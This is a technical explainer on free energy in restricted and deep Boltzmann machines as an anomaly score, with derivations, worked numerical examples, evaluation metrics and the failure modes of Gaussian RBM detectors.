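# Free energy as an anomaly score: how energy-based models flag unusual inputs and which ones they miss

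## What the free energy score is and what it is meant to detect

An energy-based model assigns every possible input a number, called its energy, which is lower for inputs that are more probable under the model. Engineers use such models to watch for unusual inputs in industrial monitoring, image recognition and similar settings. For each input v, the model computes the free energy F(v), and the detector raises an alarm if F(v) exceeds a threshold.

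Developers usually train the model on normal data alone, as Sekimoto and Yasuda (2024) describe in *Improving Interpretability of Scores in Anomaly Detection*, because anomalies are rare and may be of unknown kinds. This approach therefore assumes that any input that deserves an alarm will be improbable under a model of normal data.

The assumption sometimes holds well. In *An unsupervised spatiotemporal graphical modeling approach to anomaly detection in distributed CPS*, Liu, Ghosal and colleagues (2015) simulated a network of five interacting components, a stand-in for systems such as power plants and large buildings. They trained a model on normal operation and then simulated five faults. In each fault, one component failed and lost its links to the others. The free energies of the faulty data shifted upwards. The researchers measured how far each distribution of free energies was from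 that of the training data, with zero meaning identical. The distance was 0.01 for normal test data and between 4.17 and 21.70 for the five faults. However, these figures compare distributions over many samples. Judging inputs one at a time is harder, because two distributions can differ clearly and still overlap.

### From energy to free energy

Most of the models in question have two kinds of variable. Visible units hold the data, for instance one unit per pixel or per sensor. Hidden units hold features that the data do not record and that the model has to infer. Each joint configuration of visible values v and hidden values h has an energy E(v, h), and the Boltzmann distribution, which comes from statistical physics, converts that energy into a probability:

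p(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h)) / Z

Adding one unit of energy divides the probability by about 2.7. The constant Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add to one. It is the sum of exp(−E(v, h)) over all configurations, or an integral where the variables are real-valued.

The standard example is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (Decelle and Furtlehner, 2020) defines it as a network with one visible layer and one hidden layer, with connections only between them. Once the values of one layer are fixed, the units in the other layer are independent of each other.

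A detector needs the probability of the visible part alone, so it has to add up the contributions of all the hidden states. The free energy is the logarithm of that sum with its sign reversed:

F(v) = −log Σ_h exp(−E(v, h))

Two lines then connect it to the likelihood:

p(v) = Σ_h exp(−E(v, h)) / Z = exp(−F(v)) / Z

−log p(v) = F(v) + log Z

Since log Z is the same for every input, sorting inputs by free energy sorts them by negative log-likelihood without computing Z. Z is a sum over all the model's states, which can be far too many to enumerate. One model that Sekimoto and Yasuda trained has 784 visible and 500 hidden units, and its binary hidden layer alone has more than 10^150 possible states. For a single input, the hidden units are independent, so the sum over their states reduces to a short formula, whose exact form depends on the kind of unit.

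A toy model with one binary hidden unit and only three possible inputs shows the arithmetic.

| Input | E(v, 0) | E(v, 1) | F(v) | p(v) | −log p(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.770 | 0.26 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.184 | 1.69 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.046 | 3.07 |

Here Z is 10.89 and log Z is 2.39, which is the difference between the fourth and last columns in every row, up to rounding. The difference in free energy between two inputs determines their relative probability. C's free energy is 2.81 higher than A's, so A is exp(2.81), or about 17, times as probable. Adding 100 to every energy in the table would raise every free energy by 100 but leave the probabilities unchanged, so a free energy value has no meaning on its own, and the ranking holds only within a single fixed model. A score of −50 from one RBM can't be compared with a score of −80 from another, and a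 threshold that suited a model before retraining may be useless afterwards.

The p(v) in these equations is the model's own distribution, which may differ from the one that produced the data. The identity holds exactly even for a badly trained model, but the free energies then rank inputs by the wrong probabilities.

The name can confuse readers who know physics. As Sekimoto and Yasuda note, "free energy" strictly means −log Z, a property of the whole system. F(v) is calculated the same way but with the visible units fixed at v, so each input has its own value.

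### What an alarm is supposed to mean

A high free energy means that an input has low density under the model. Users usually want to know whether the input is anomalous, and the literature has never settled on a vocabulary for that. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues cite a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that applying this definition requires choosing a measure of deviation and a value for "markedly". They also find that researchers use the names of these neighbouring fields interchangeably, although the test protocols differ.

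An anomaly is an input that departs from the pattern of normal data, wherever it comes from. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, even if it looks normal, while an in-distribution input comes from the same source. Suppose a model is trained on readings from a sensor in one factory. A very unusual reading from that sensor, still working properly, is an anomaly but in-distribution, while an ordinary reading from a sensor in another factory is OOD but may not be an anomaly.

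In practice, people use a detector to catch a rare but valid event, a corrupted input, an input from another source, or an input that a downstream model will get wrong. Low density is only a proxy for each of these.

Rare valid events best match what the score is meant to detect, which is low probability density, but users may not want them flagged. A record temperature or an unusually large but legitimate payment has low density because such events seldom happen. If the user sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs fall below it, one normal input in twenty will raise an alarm even under a perfect model. A meteorologist may want those alarms, but a bank's fraud team probably does not.

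Whether a detector flags a corrupted input depends on the type of corruption. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gives sensor failure as a typical reason to want a detector. A failing sensor that emits random values will usually produce combinations that the training data never contained. But a sensor stuck at its most common reading produces a stream of high-density values, which a model that scores each reading separately has no basis for flagging. Training data can also contain measurement noise, which Salehi and colleagues describe as unavoidable in physical investigations, and a model trained on noisy records will count a certain amount of noise as normal.

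An input's density does not necessarily show which source it came from, because two sources can overlap. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, includes automobiles and trucks. Its sister collection, CIFAR-100, has different classes, but one of them is the pickup truck, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention. A test that treats CIFAR-100 as OOD will count a miss when the detector accepts a pickup truck, though few people would call that image strange. Density can also mislead even when the sources look very different. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that several kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

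The score is least suited to detecting a downstream classifier's mistakes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats predicting a classifier's errors and detecting OOD inputs as two separate problems. Its CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled 4.96% of the test images, all of which came from the same source as the training images. Such errors can occur where data are plentiful but two classes look alike, and a density model fitted without labels contains no information about the boundary between them. A classifier may also correctly label a photograph from an unfamiliar camera. Flagging that photograph as unusual would be correct, but would not mean the label was likely to be wrong.

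### Measuring a detector

The choice of target determines which inputs count as positives when researchers test a detector. Researchers often use three measures to report the results. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to score higher than anomalies. AUC-PR (or AUPR), the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes how the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies changes as the threshold falls and the detector catches more anomalies. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs.

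If twenty normal inputs have free energies of 1 through 20 and four anomalies score 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30, the anomalies score higher than 12, 18, 20 and 20 of the normal inputs, respectively. That is 70 of the 80 possible anomaly-normal pairs, so AUROC is 0.875. A threshold of 19.5 accepts nineteen of the twenty normal inputs, along with the anomalies at 12.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is 50%. AUC-PR is calculated here by ranking the inputs from highest to lowest score and averaging the share of anomalies found up to and including each anomaly. Those shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/12, which average 0.73.

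Now let normal inputs be ten times as common, with the same spread of scores.

| Measure | 20 normal, 4 anomalous | 200 normal, 4 anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% |
| AUC-PR, anomalies as positives | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Genuine alarms at threshold 19.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 12 |

AUROC and FPR95 stay the same after the change, although the person who answers the alarms would notice it at once. This is why Hendrycks and Gimpel also report AUC-PR and insist on stating which class is positive. When they used their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence to predict its errors, the same scores gave an AUROC of 93%, an AUC-PR of 100% with correct classifications as positives, and an AUC-PR of 43% with errors as positives, where random scores would have given 5%.

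Papers use two opposite conventions for FPR95. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat normal inputs as positives, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, as in the definition above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat anomalies as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. In the example, catching at least 95% of four anomalies means catching all four. The threshold must drop below 12.5, and eight of the twenty normal inputs then raise an alarm, which gives 40% instead of 50%. The negatives can also differ. *Average of Pruning* (2023) uses FPR95 both for OOD detection, where the negatives are OOD inputs, and for misclassification detection,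 where they are the classifier's own mistakes. Before comparing FPR95 values from two papers, a reader should check which inputs each paper treats as positives and which as negatives.

### Three families of model and the origin of the idea

The way the score is computed depends on the model. Boltzmann machines, including the RBM, have hidden units, and summing over their states gives the free energy F(v) of an input v. A deep energy network is a neural network that maps the input directly to an energy. It has no hidden states to sum over, so this energy is used in place of F(v).

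The third family consists of ordinary classifiers. A classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and then converts the logits into class probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues treat the negative of each logit as the energy of the input paired with that class, and sum over classes much as an RBM sums over hidden states. This gives the logit energy, −T log Σ exp(logit/T), where the temperature T is a scaling constant. Classifier training fits label probabilities but does not directly fit the density of inputs, so this score is less closely tied to −log p(v) than the free energy of a Boltzmann machine. The score is convenient because it needs no retraining, and it is still in use. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to plant disease classifiers.

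*A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) proposed Boltzmann learning for a different purpose, which was to run large searches for solutions that satisfy many constraints at once. Geoffrey Hinton had built on the Hopfield network, which stores each pattern as a valley of low energy (Nobel Prize teaching material, 2024). Paul Smolensky introduced the restricted version in 1986 under the name Harmonium. According to Decelle and Furtlehner, it became important in machine learning only later, when Hinton's contrastive divergence made it possible to learn realistic data. This approximate training method takes a few sampling steps starting from each data point.

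The proposal to detect novelty by low density came from separate work, including Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which followed a 1993 conference paper of the same title. Industrial users could not be sure that a trained network would remain reliable in routine service. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, gave a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues summarise the idea as refusing to predict where the input density is low, because the network probably had too few examples there to decide reliably. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) took a similar approach in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to normal medical signals and using it to detect epileptic seizures.

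Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, formalize Bishop's rule by calling an input normal if its density exceeds some value λ. For an energy-based model, p(v) > λ is equivalent to F(v) < −log λ − log Z, so a threshold on the free energy applies the same rule. Without log Z, though, a user who has chosen λ cannot calculate the matching free energy threshold, and normally has to set it by looking at the scores of normal data.

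## Computing the free energy of a Boltzmann machine

The free energy of an RBM with H binary hidden units involves a sum over 2^H hidden states. Because the hidden units are independent given the input, this sum equals a product of H factors, one for each unit.

### Binary units

An RBM whose units are all 0 or 1 has the energy

E(v, h) = −Σ_i a_i v_i − Σ_j b_j h_j − Σ_ij v_i w_ij h_j

where a_i is the bias of visible unit i, b_j is the bias of hidden unit j, and w_ij is the weight between them. For a given input, everything that multiplies h_j adds up to a single number, the unit's total input x_j = b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij. The energy is then −Σ_i a_i v_i − Σ_j x_j h_j, and the sum in the definition of F becomes

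Σ_h exp(−E(v, h)) = exp(Σ_i a_i v_i) · Σ_h exp(Σ_j x_j h_j)

Two hidden units have four joint states, which contribute 1 + exp(x_1) + exp(x_2) + exp(x_1 + x_2). That is the product (1 + exp(x_1))(1 + exp(x_2)). Each further unit multiplies the total by another factor of the same kind, so the sum over 2^H states equals a product of H factors. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

F(v) = −Σ_i a_i v_i − Σ_j log(1 + exp(x_j))

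The function log(1 + exp(x)) is the softplus. It is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large and positive. Hidden unit j therefore lowers the free energy by roughly x_j if its feature is present in the input, and barely changes it otherwise.

A model with two visible bits and one hidden unit shows what the free energy adds to checking each bit separately. Both visible biases are −2, both weights are 4 and the hidden bias is −4.

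| Input | −Σ a_i v_i | Total input x | softplus(x) | F(v) | p(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −4 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.395 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.307 | 0.105 each |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4.018 | −0.018 | 0.395 |

Each bit is on half the time, so a detector that scored the bits independently would give all four inputs a probability of 0.25. The RBM gives a higher free energy to the two inputs in which the bits disagree. These mismatches still make up 21% of the toy model's samples. With weights of 10, visible biases of −5 and a hidden bias of −10, each of the two mismatched inputs would have a probability of only 0.007.

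### Real-valued units

For real-valued data, Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, replaces the visible bias term with a squared distance and divides each input by its noise level σ_i:

E(v, h) = Σ_i (v_i − a_i)² / (2σ_i²) − Σ_j b_j h_j − Σ_ij (v_i / σ_i) w_ij h_j

The squared distance does not involve h, so it passes through the sum unchanged and the rest factorises as before:

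F(v) = Σ_i (v_i − a_i)² / (2σ_i²) − Σ_j log(1 + exp(b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij / σ_i))

The first part is the quadratic term and the second, including its minus sign, is the structural term. *Investigating Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines in Regime Detection* (Rentala, 2026) derives the same formula for standardised financial data and plots the two parts separately. The quadratic term dominates far from the visible bias because it grows with the square of the distance, while the softplus grows only linearly.

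Papers differ in how they scale the interaction by σ. *Gaussian-binary Restricted Boltzmann Machines on Modeling Natural Image Statistics* (Wang, Melchior and Wiskott, 2014) divides it by σ² instead of σ, which makes the weights σ times as large for the same distribution. If σ is 2, a weight of 4 in this convention and an input of 2 contribute 2 to the total input. Code written for Hinton's convention would compute 4 from the same saved weight and input, and return a plausible but wrong score. The two conventions agree when σ is 1, the usual setting after standardising the data.

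Hidden units can also have more than two states. In *The Gaussian-Multinoulli Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Kapasi, Elfouly and colleagues (2025) give each hidden unit q possible states, each with its own bias and weights. The same derivation then gives the logarithm of a sum of q exponentials in place of each unit's softplus. This equals the ordinary softplus when q = 2 and one state has a total input of zero.

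The formula's result can be read as a negative log-likelihood only if Z is finite. Z is always finite when the hidden units are binary and the visible units are Gaussian. Hinton warns that if the hidden units are also Gaussian and the weights are large enough, the energy has no lower bound. A program can still compute a number for each input in that case, but the model doesn't define a probability distribution.

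### Records with several types of data

*Outlier Detection on Mixed-Type Data* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2016) uses a mixed-variate RBM (Mv.RBM) to score records that combine different types of data, such as a customer's income, marital status and number of purchases. The Mv.RBM has one binary hidden layer and a different energy term for each type of visible unit.

| Type of value | Visible term | Contribution to total input x_j |
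|---|---|---|
| Binary | −a v | w_j v |
| Real, with σ = 1 | v²/2 − a v | w_j v |
| Nominal, category c | −a_c | w_jc |
| Count | log v! − a v | w_j v |

The free energy is the sum of the visible terms minus the sum of the softplus values. Different types of visible units interact only through the hidden units, so a new type needs only one more row in the table, with no separate formula for each pair of types.

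The count row comes from the Poisson distribution. If a count has no connections to the hidden layer, its probability is proportional to exp(a v)/v!, which gives a Poisson distribution with mean exp(a). For a mean of 3, the visible term is −1.50 at a count of 3 and 4.12 at a count of 10, so a count of 10 is exp(5.62), or about 276, times less probable.

A common alternative for nominal data is to code each category as a separate binary unit. Do and colleagues object that the model can then switch on two categories at once. With the same parameters, both codings still give a valid record the same F, since only one category's bias and weights enter the sum. But the binary coding adds impossible records to Z, which changes the parameters learned in training. A longer paper by Do, Tran and Venkatesh, *Energy-Based Anomaly Detection for Mixed Data*, stacks several such models and combines their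 rankings.

### Deep Boltzmann machines and the mean-field bound

A deep Boltzmann machine has two or more hidden layers, with connections between neighbouring layers. Fixing the input no longer makes all the hidden units independent, because the first hidden layer depends on the second. With two hidden layers, softplus terms can still sum out one layer, but the calculation must be repeated for every state of the other. *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) uses hidden layers of 48 and 24 units, so an exact free energy would need about 17 million such calculations per record, one for each state of the 24-unit layer.

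The usual substitute is an upper bound. For any probability distribution q(h) over the hidden states,

F(v) = −log Σ_h q(h) · exp(−E(v, h)) / q(h) ≤ Σ_h q(h) E(v, h) + Σ_h q(h) log q(h)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the expected energy minus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is over the hidden states. The bound exceeds F by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the true distribution of h given v, and equals F when the two distributions are the same.

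The mean-field method restricts q to distributions in which the hidden units are independent and unit j is on with probability μ_j. No unit multiplies itself in the energy function, so the expected energy is the energy with each h_j replaced by μ_j, and the bound becomes E(v, μ) minus the entropy H(μ). To find μ, the program sets each μ_j to 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function of the unit's total input x from the neighbouring layers, and repeats this for all the layers until the values settle. Niimi uses 10 rounds of updates.

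In an ordinary RBM, the hidden units are independent given v, so the bound is exact. Hinton lists expected energy minus entropy as one of three equivalent formulas for F. In the two-bit example, the input (1, 0) gives the hidden unit a total input of 0, so μ = 0.5. The expected energy is 2 and the entropy is 0.693, so the difference is 1.307, as in the table.

Niimi's detector leaves out the entropy and uses E(v, μ) alone. On records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, the entropy averaged 6.48 for anomalies and 6.04 for normal records, so subtracting it narrowed the gap between their scores and made detection slightly worse. Leaving out the entropy also widens the gap in the two-bit example, from 1.33 to 1.93, with mismatched inputs scoring 2 and matched ones 0.072.

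Niimi attributes the harm to the bound becoming looser for anomalous inputs. This explanation is doubtful because the entropy does not measure how far the bound exceeds F. A single RBM has no such gap, yet Niimi found almost the same entropy difference there (0.42 against 0.43). Without the entropy, the score is no longer the negative log-likelihood and may rank anomalies better or worse. In Niimi's preliminary runs on other datasets, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

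### Code and cost

The following pseudocode computes the free energy of a binary or Gaussian RBM, using Hinton's convention for σ. W has one row per visible unit and one column per hidden unit.

```
function softplus(x):
    return max(x, 0) + log1p(exp(-abs(x)))

function free_energy(v, a, b, W, sigma, type):
    if type is "binary":
        visible = -sum(a * v)
        x = b + transpose(W) @ v
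    if type is "gaussian":
        visible = sum((v - a)^2 / (2 * sigma^2))
        x = b + transpose(W) @ (v / sigma)
    return visible - sum(softplus(x))
```

Computing the softplus directly as log(1 + exp(x)) is unsafe for large x because exp(x) overflows, at about x = 709 in double precision and x = 88 in single precision. Many numerical libraries then return infinity, which makes F minus infinity, so an extreme input would get the lowest possible score and pass as normal. The version above uses the identity log(1 + exp(x)) = x + log(1 + exp(−x)) for positive x, so it never takes the exponential of a positive number. It uses log1p(y) because that function computes log(1 + y) accurately when y is tiny. A simple way to test the program is to build an RBM with a few hidden units, add up exp(−E) over all their states and compare the negative log of the sum with F.

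Multiplying the input by W takes almost all the computation, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of visible units times the number of hidden units. A model with 784 visible and 500 hidden units needs 392,000 multiplications and 500 softplus evaluations per input. A deep Boltzmann machine repeats the multiplications between its hidden layers in every mean-field round. Niimi's small model still scored a thousand bank records in 1.56 milliseconds on a laptop processor, compared with 4.42 milliseconds for an autoencoder, a network that scores records by how badly it reconstructs them.

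### Comparing free energies from different models

Free energies are comparable only under the same Z. Hinton's check for overfitting therefore compares the average free energy of the training data with that of held-out data at the same point in training, when both are computed with the same weights. If the held-out average rises relative to the training average, the model is overfitting. Comparing either average with its own earlier value means very little, because log Z can also change a lot as the weights change.

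In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks* (2008), Salakhutdinov and Murray measured how large these changes can be. They trained three RBMs with 500 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, using contrastive divergence with one sampling step, three steps, or a number that rose gradually to 25. They then estimated log Z by annealed importance sampling, which starts from a simple model with a known Z and moves through thousands of intermediate models to the trained RBM. The last column below is calculated from the other two, since the mean free energy equals −(mean log probability) − log Z.

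| Sampling steps | Estimated log Z | Mean log probability of test images | Implied mean F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350.15 | −125.53 | −224.62 |
| 3 | 280.09 | −105.50 | −174.59 |
| Up to 25 | 451.28 | −86.34 | −364.94 |

The three-step model fits the test images better than the one-step model by 20 units of log probability, but its mean free energy is 50 units higher. Choosing the model with the lower mean free energy would therefore select the one that fits the test images less well.

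The same problem arises if an engineer trains one RBM for each operating mode of a machine and assigns a reading to the mode with the lowest free energy. For the equivalent case of one RBM per class, Hinton recommends using labelled data to learn a constant for each model that stands in for its log Z. Another of his methods avoids the problem by training a single RBM with extra visible units for the class label. The free energies of an input under different labels are then comparable because they come from the same model.

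Hinton describes a method for handling missing values that drops the visible units for whatever values a record lacks. He points out that this creates a family of models that share weights. Each model has its own Z, so the scores of a complete record and a record with three missing fields are not comparable.

### Comparing free energies across histories

Many monitoring systems score a series of readings, where what counts as normal depends on what has just happened. A conditional RBM models the current reading v given a vector u of earlier readings. Mnih, Larochelle and Hinton (2012), in *Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Structured Output Prediction*, let u shift the visible and hidden biases and leave the weights alone. The free energy F(v, u) is the usual formula with the shifted biases, and the conditional probability is

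p(v | u) = exp(−F(v, u)) / Z(u), where Z(u) = Σ_v′ exp(−F(v′, u))

The surprise of a reading is therefore F(v, u) + log Z(u), where log Z(u) changes from one moment to the next even though the model's parameters stay fixed. Sutskever, Hinton and Taylor explain in *The Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machine* that the partition function depends on the previous hidden state because the biases do. In *Dynamical Binary Latent Variable Models for 3D Human Pose Tracking*, Taylor, Sigal and colleagues write Z as a function of the preceding poses and note that computing it exactly is intractable. Both papers address learning and prediction, but their equations also imply that log Z(u) matters when comparing anomaly scores from different moments.

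Take one Gaussian visible unit and one binary hidden unit, with w = 2, σ = 1 and a visible bias of 0. The history affects only the hidden bias b. Then

F(v) = v²/2 − softplus(b + 2v)

Z = ∫ exp(−v²/2) dv + exp(b) ∫ exp(−v²/2 + 2v) dv

The exponent in the second integral equals −(v − 2)²/2 + 2, so that integral is exp(2) times the first, which is √(2π). This gives

log Z = 0.919 + softplus(b + 2)

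where 0.919 is half the logarithm of 2π and does not depend on the history. Suppose that the current reading is v = 0 and compare two histories.

| Hidden bias set by history | F(0) | log Z − 0.919 | Surprise − 0.919 | Density at v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.018 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 0.358 |
| 1 | −1.313 | 3.049 | 1.735 | 0.070 |

The reading's density is about five times lower after the second history than after the first, although F alone suggests it is about 3.7 times higher. Raising the hidden bias increases exp(−F) at v = 0, but increases it far more around v = 2, where most of the probability now lies. The same reversal occurs whenever b rises, because at v = 0, F is −softplus(b), which always falls, while the surprise contains softplus(b + 2) − softplus(b), which always rises.

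In a factory, v might be the standardised flow through a pipe, and the history might include a valve that has just opened. A flow sensor stuck at 0 should then raise an alarm, but the free energy of its reading would be lower than it was while the valve was shut.

F also has no fixed meaning across histories. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) leaves out a bias on the conditioning units because the normalisation would cancel it. More generally, adding any function g(u) to the energy raises F by g(u) and lowers log Z(u) by the same amount, so every conditional probability stays the same. Two programs could therefore implement identical conditional distributions but produce differently shaped plots of F over time. This can happen by accident if one program writes the Gaussian term as (v − a)²/2 and the other as v²/2 − a v. The two differ by a²/2, which is a harmless constant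 in an ordinary RBM but varies over time if the history sets a.

Rentala trained a conditional RBM on daily market data, with biases that depended on the previous five days, and plotted free energy from 2013 to 2025 as a relative measure of surprise under a fixed model. The paper's free energy formulas use the static biases and omit the history-dependent partition function Z(u). If the plotted scores also use the static biases, they are comparable, but they measure how surprising each day would be after five exactly average days. If they use the history-dependent biases, omitting log Z(u) could change how the days rank. The large spike reported for the 2020 market crash may well remain after correcting for this, but smaller differences between days are less reliable.

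Adding the missing term takes a lot of computation when there are several hidden units. The Gaussian integral then produces terms that couple the units, so Z(u) no longer factorises and computing it exactly means summing over all 2^H hidden states. Salakhutdinov and Murray did this for RBMs with 25 hidden units, which have about 34 million states, but a conditional model would need the calculation again at each time step. The surprise of a series is the sum of the surprises of its readings (Osogami, 2017, *Boltzmann machines for time-series*), so scoring a series requires log Z for every step. Annealed importance sampling can estimate the ratio between the Z values of two histories, but its errors then affect the score.

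The program can avoid computing Z by comparing each reading only with alternatives under the same history. It draws many readings from p(v | u) and reports the share whose free energy is at least as high as the observed reading's. A small share means the reading is unusual for that moment. In the example above, the share for v = 0 is about 97% after the first history and 8% after the second, which restores the correct order, with v = 0 more unusual after the second history.

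## How the Gaussian quadratic term distorts the score

The quadratic term in a Gaussian RBM's free energy gives rare but valid extreme inputs scores that are too high. Real anomalies can also score too low, either because they combine features that never occurred together in training or because they break a correlation too strong for the model to represent. All three errors result from the shape of the model's density.

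### A mixture of Gaussians with equal widths

If all visible units have the same noise level σ, the energy for a given hidden state h is

E(v, h) = |v − a|² / (2σ²) − b·h − v·Wh / σ

where |v − a| is the distance between v and a. Completing the square combines the two terms that contain v:

E(v, h) = |v − m(h)|² / (2σ²) − b·h − (|m(h)|² − |a|²) / (2σ²), with m(h) = a + σWh

Only the first term now depends on v, so exp(−E) is a Gaussian bump of width σ around the centre m(h). Summing over the hidden states gives

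p(v) = Σ_h π(h) · N(v; m(h), σ²)

N is a Gaussian density with standard deviation σ in every direction. The weight π(h), the probability of hidden state h, is proportional to exp(b·h + (|m(h)|² − |a|²) / (2σ²)). A Gaussian RBM with H hidden units is therefore a mixture of up to 2^H Gaussians of the same width. Wang and colleagues derive the same result with a different scaling of the weights.

This mixture has Gaussian tails however many hidden units it has. Let R be the distance from a to the farthest centre. An input at a larger distance r from a is at least r − R from every centre, so its density is at most a constant times exp(−(r − R)² / (2σ²)). Extra hidden units can increase R, but the density still falls at a Gaussian rate beyond it. The same is true of hidden units with more than two states. In the model of Kapasi and colleagues, m hidden units with q states each give up to q^m centres,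 but the covariance around each centre is fixed.

### False alarms on valid extremes

Many kinds of data have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Student's t distribution is a common model for such data. Its density falls as a power of the distance from the mean, and its tails are heavier when it has fewer degrees of freedom. This table gives the share of values more than a given distance from the mean, on either side.

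| Distance from the mean | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, unit variance | Standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 25 | 1 in 22 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 72 | 1 in 370 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 309 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 7 × 10^22 |

Suppose an engineer fits a standard Gaussian to such data and uses it to choose a threshold that should produce one false alarm in 10,000 readings. The threshold will be 3.89 standard deviations from the mean, but about 67 readings in 10,000 will exceed it.

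With many features, such extremes become common. If a record has 19 independent features with this Student-t distribution, about one record in 17 contains at least one value beyond five standard deviations. That value alone adds more than 12.5 nats (units of natural log probability) to the quadratic term. For 19 standard Gaussian features, the whole quadratic term averages 9.5 nats, with a standard deviation of about 3.

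Choosing the threshold from the scores of real normal data restores the intended number of false alarms but does not correct the ranking of inputs. For two independent features, the quadratic term is 12.5 at (5, 0) and 9 at (3, 3), so a Gaussian model ranks (5, 0) as more unusual. If both features have the Student-t distribution in the table, the true log-density is 6.5 nats lower at (5, 0) than at the centre and 9.2 nats lower at (3, 3), so (3, 3) is the rarer input. Valid extremes therefore cause many of the allowed false alarms, and subtler anomalies fall below the threshold.

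Hidden units can reduce this error within the range of the training data by placing some centres among the extremes. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works by training 200 RBMs on mixtures of two Laplace-distributed signals, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The average log-likelihood of test data was −2.837 for a single Gaussian, −2.807 for the RBMs and −2.692 for the true distribution, so the RBMs closed only about a fifth of the gap between the single Gaussian and the true distribution. Independent component analysis, which looks for independent non-Gaussian signals, scored −2.738 and closed about two-thirds. In one successfully trained RBM with two hidden units, 98% of the probability belonged to the state with both units off, which is a single Gaussian.

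### Combinations that never occurred in training

For example, a machine in normal operation might sometimes run hot and sometimes run at high pressure, but never both at once. After scaling, its normal readings form three clusters, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). An RBM with two hidden units can place a centre on each cluster with σ = 1, a = (0, 0), w₁ = (4, 0), w₂ = (0, 4) and both hidden biases equal to −8.

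| Input | Quadratic term | Structural term | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.0007 | −0.0007 |
| (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 8 | −8.0007 | −0.0007 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | −16.0007 | −0.0007 |

The dangerous combination (4, 4) has the same free energy as the three normal clusters. The quadratic term there is 16, but both hidden units switch on and cancel it. A quarter of the model's samples would fall around this point, where there are no training data.

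The formula for π(h) shows why. For any two hidden units, with the others off,

π(both on) · π(both off) = π(only 1 on) · π(only 2 on) · exp(w₁·w₂)

In this example w₁·w₂ is 0, so if the three normal clusters are equally common, the fourth must be as common as they are. If the two features push the same readings in the same direction, w₁·w₂ is positive and the combination becomes even more probable. Wang and colleagues point out that a Gaussian RBM can freely place and weight only the centres with at most one hidden unit on, and these determine all the others.

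Adding another hidden unit could prevent the miss. With a = (1, 1), weights (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and hidden biases 2, −6 and −6, the free energy is −1.13 at all three normal clusters and 4.74 at (4, 4), so the density at (4, 4) is about 350 times lower than at the clusters. Training only weakly favors such a solution, because placing a quarter of the probability on (4, 4) lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data by just log(4/3), or 0.29 nats.

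Larger models have too many possible hidden states to check them all. Wang and colleagues also trained an RBM with 196 hidden units, which has about 10^59 possible hidden states. They trained it on 40,000 image patches, which can have covered only a tiny fraction of those states. States with two or more hidden units on held an estimated 95% of the model's probability.

Accepting new combinations is often useful. An ordinary new photograph combines familiar edges in a new way, so a detector that flagged every new combination would be useless. But the free energy doesn't separate harmless new combinations from dangerous ones unless the training data have shaped the model in that region of the input space.

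### Broken correlations and the variance floor

The covariance of a mixture of equal-width Gaussians is the covariance of its centres plus σ² in every direction. The model's variance is therefore at least σ² in every direction, however many hidden units it has. With standardised data and the usual σ = 1, this minimum equals the full variance of each feature, though some combinations of features may vary far less.

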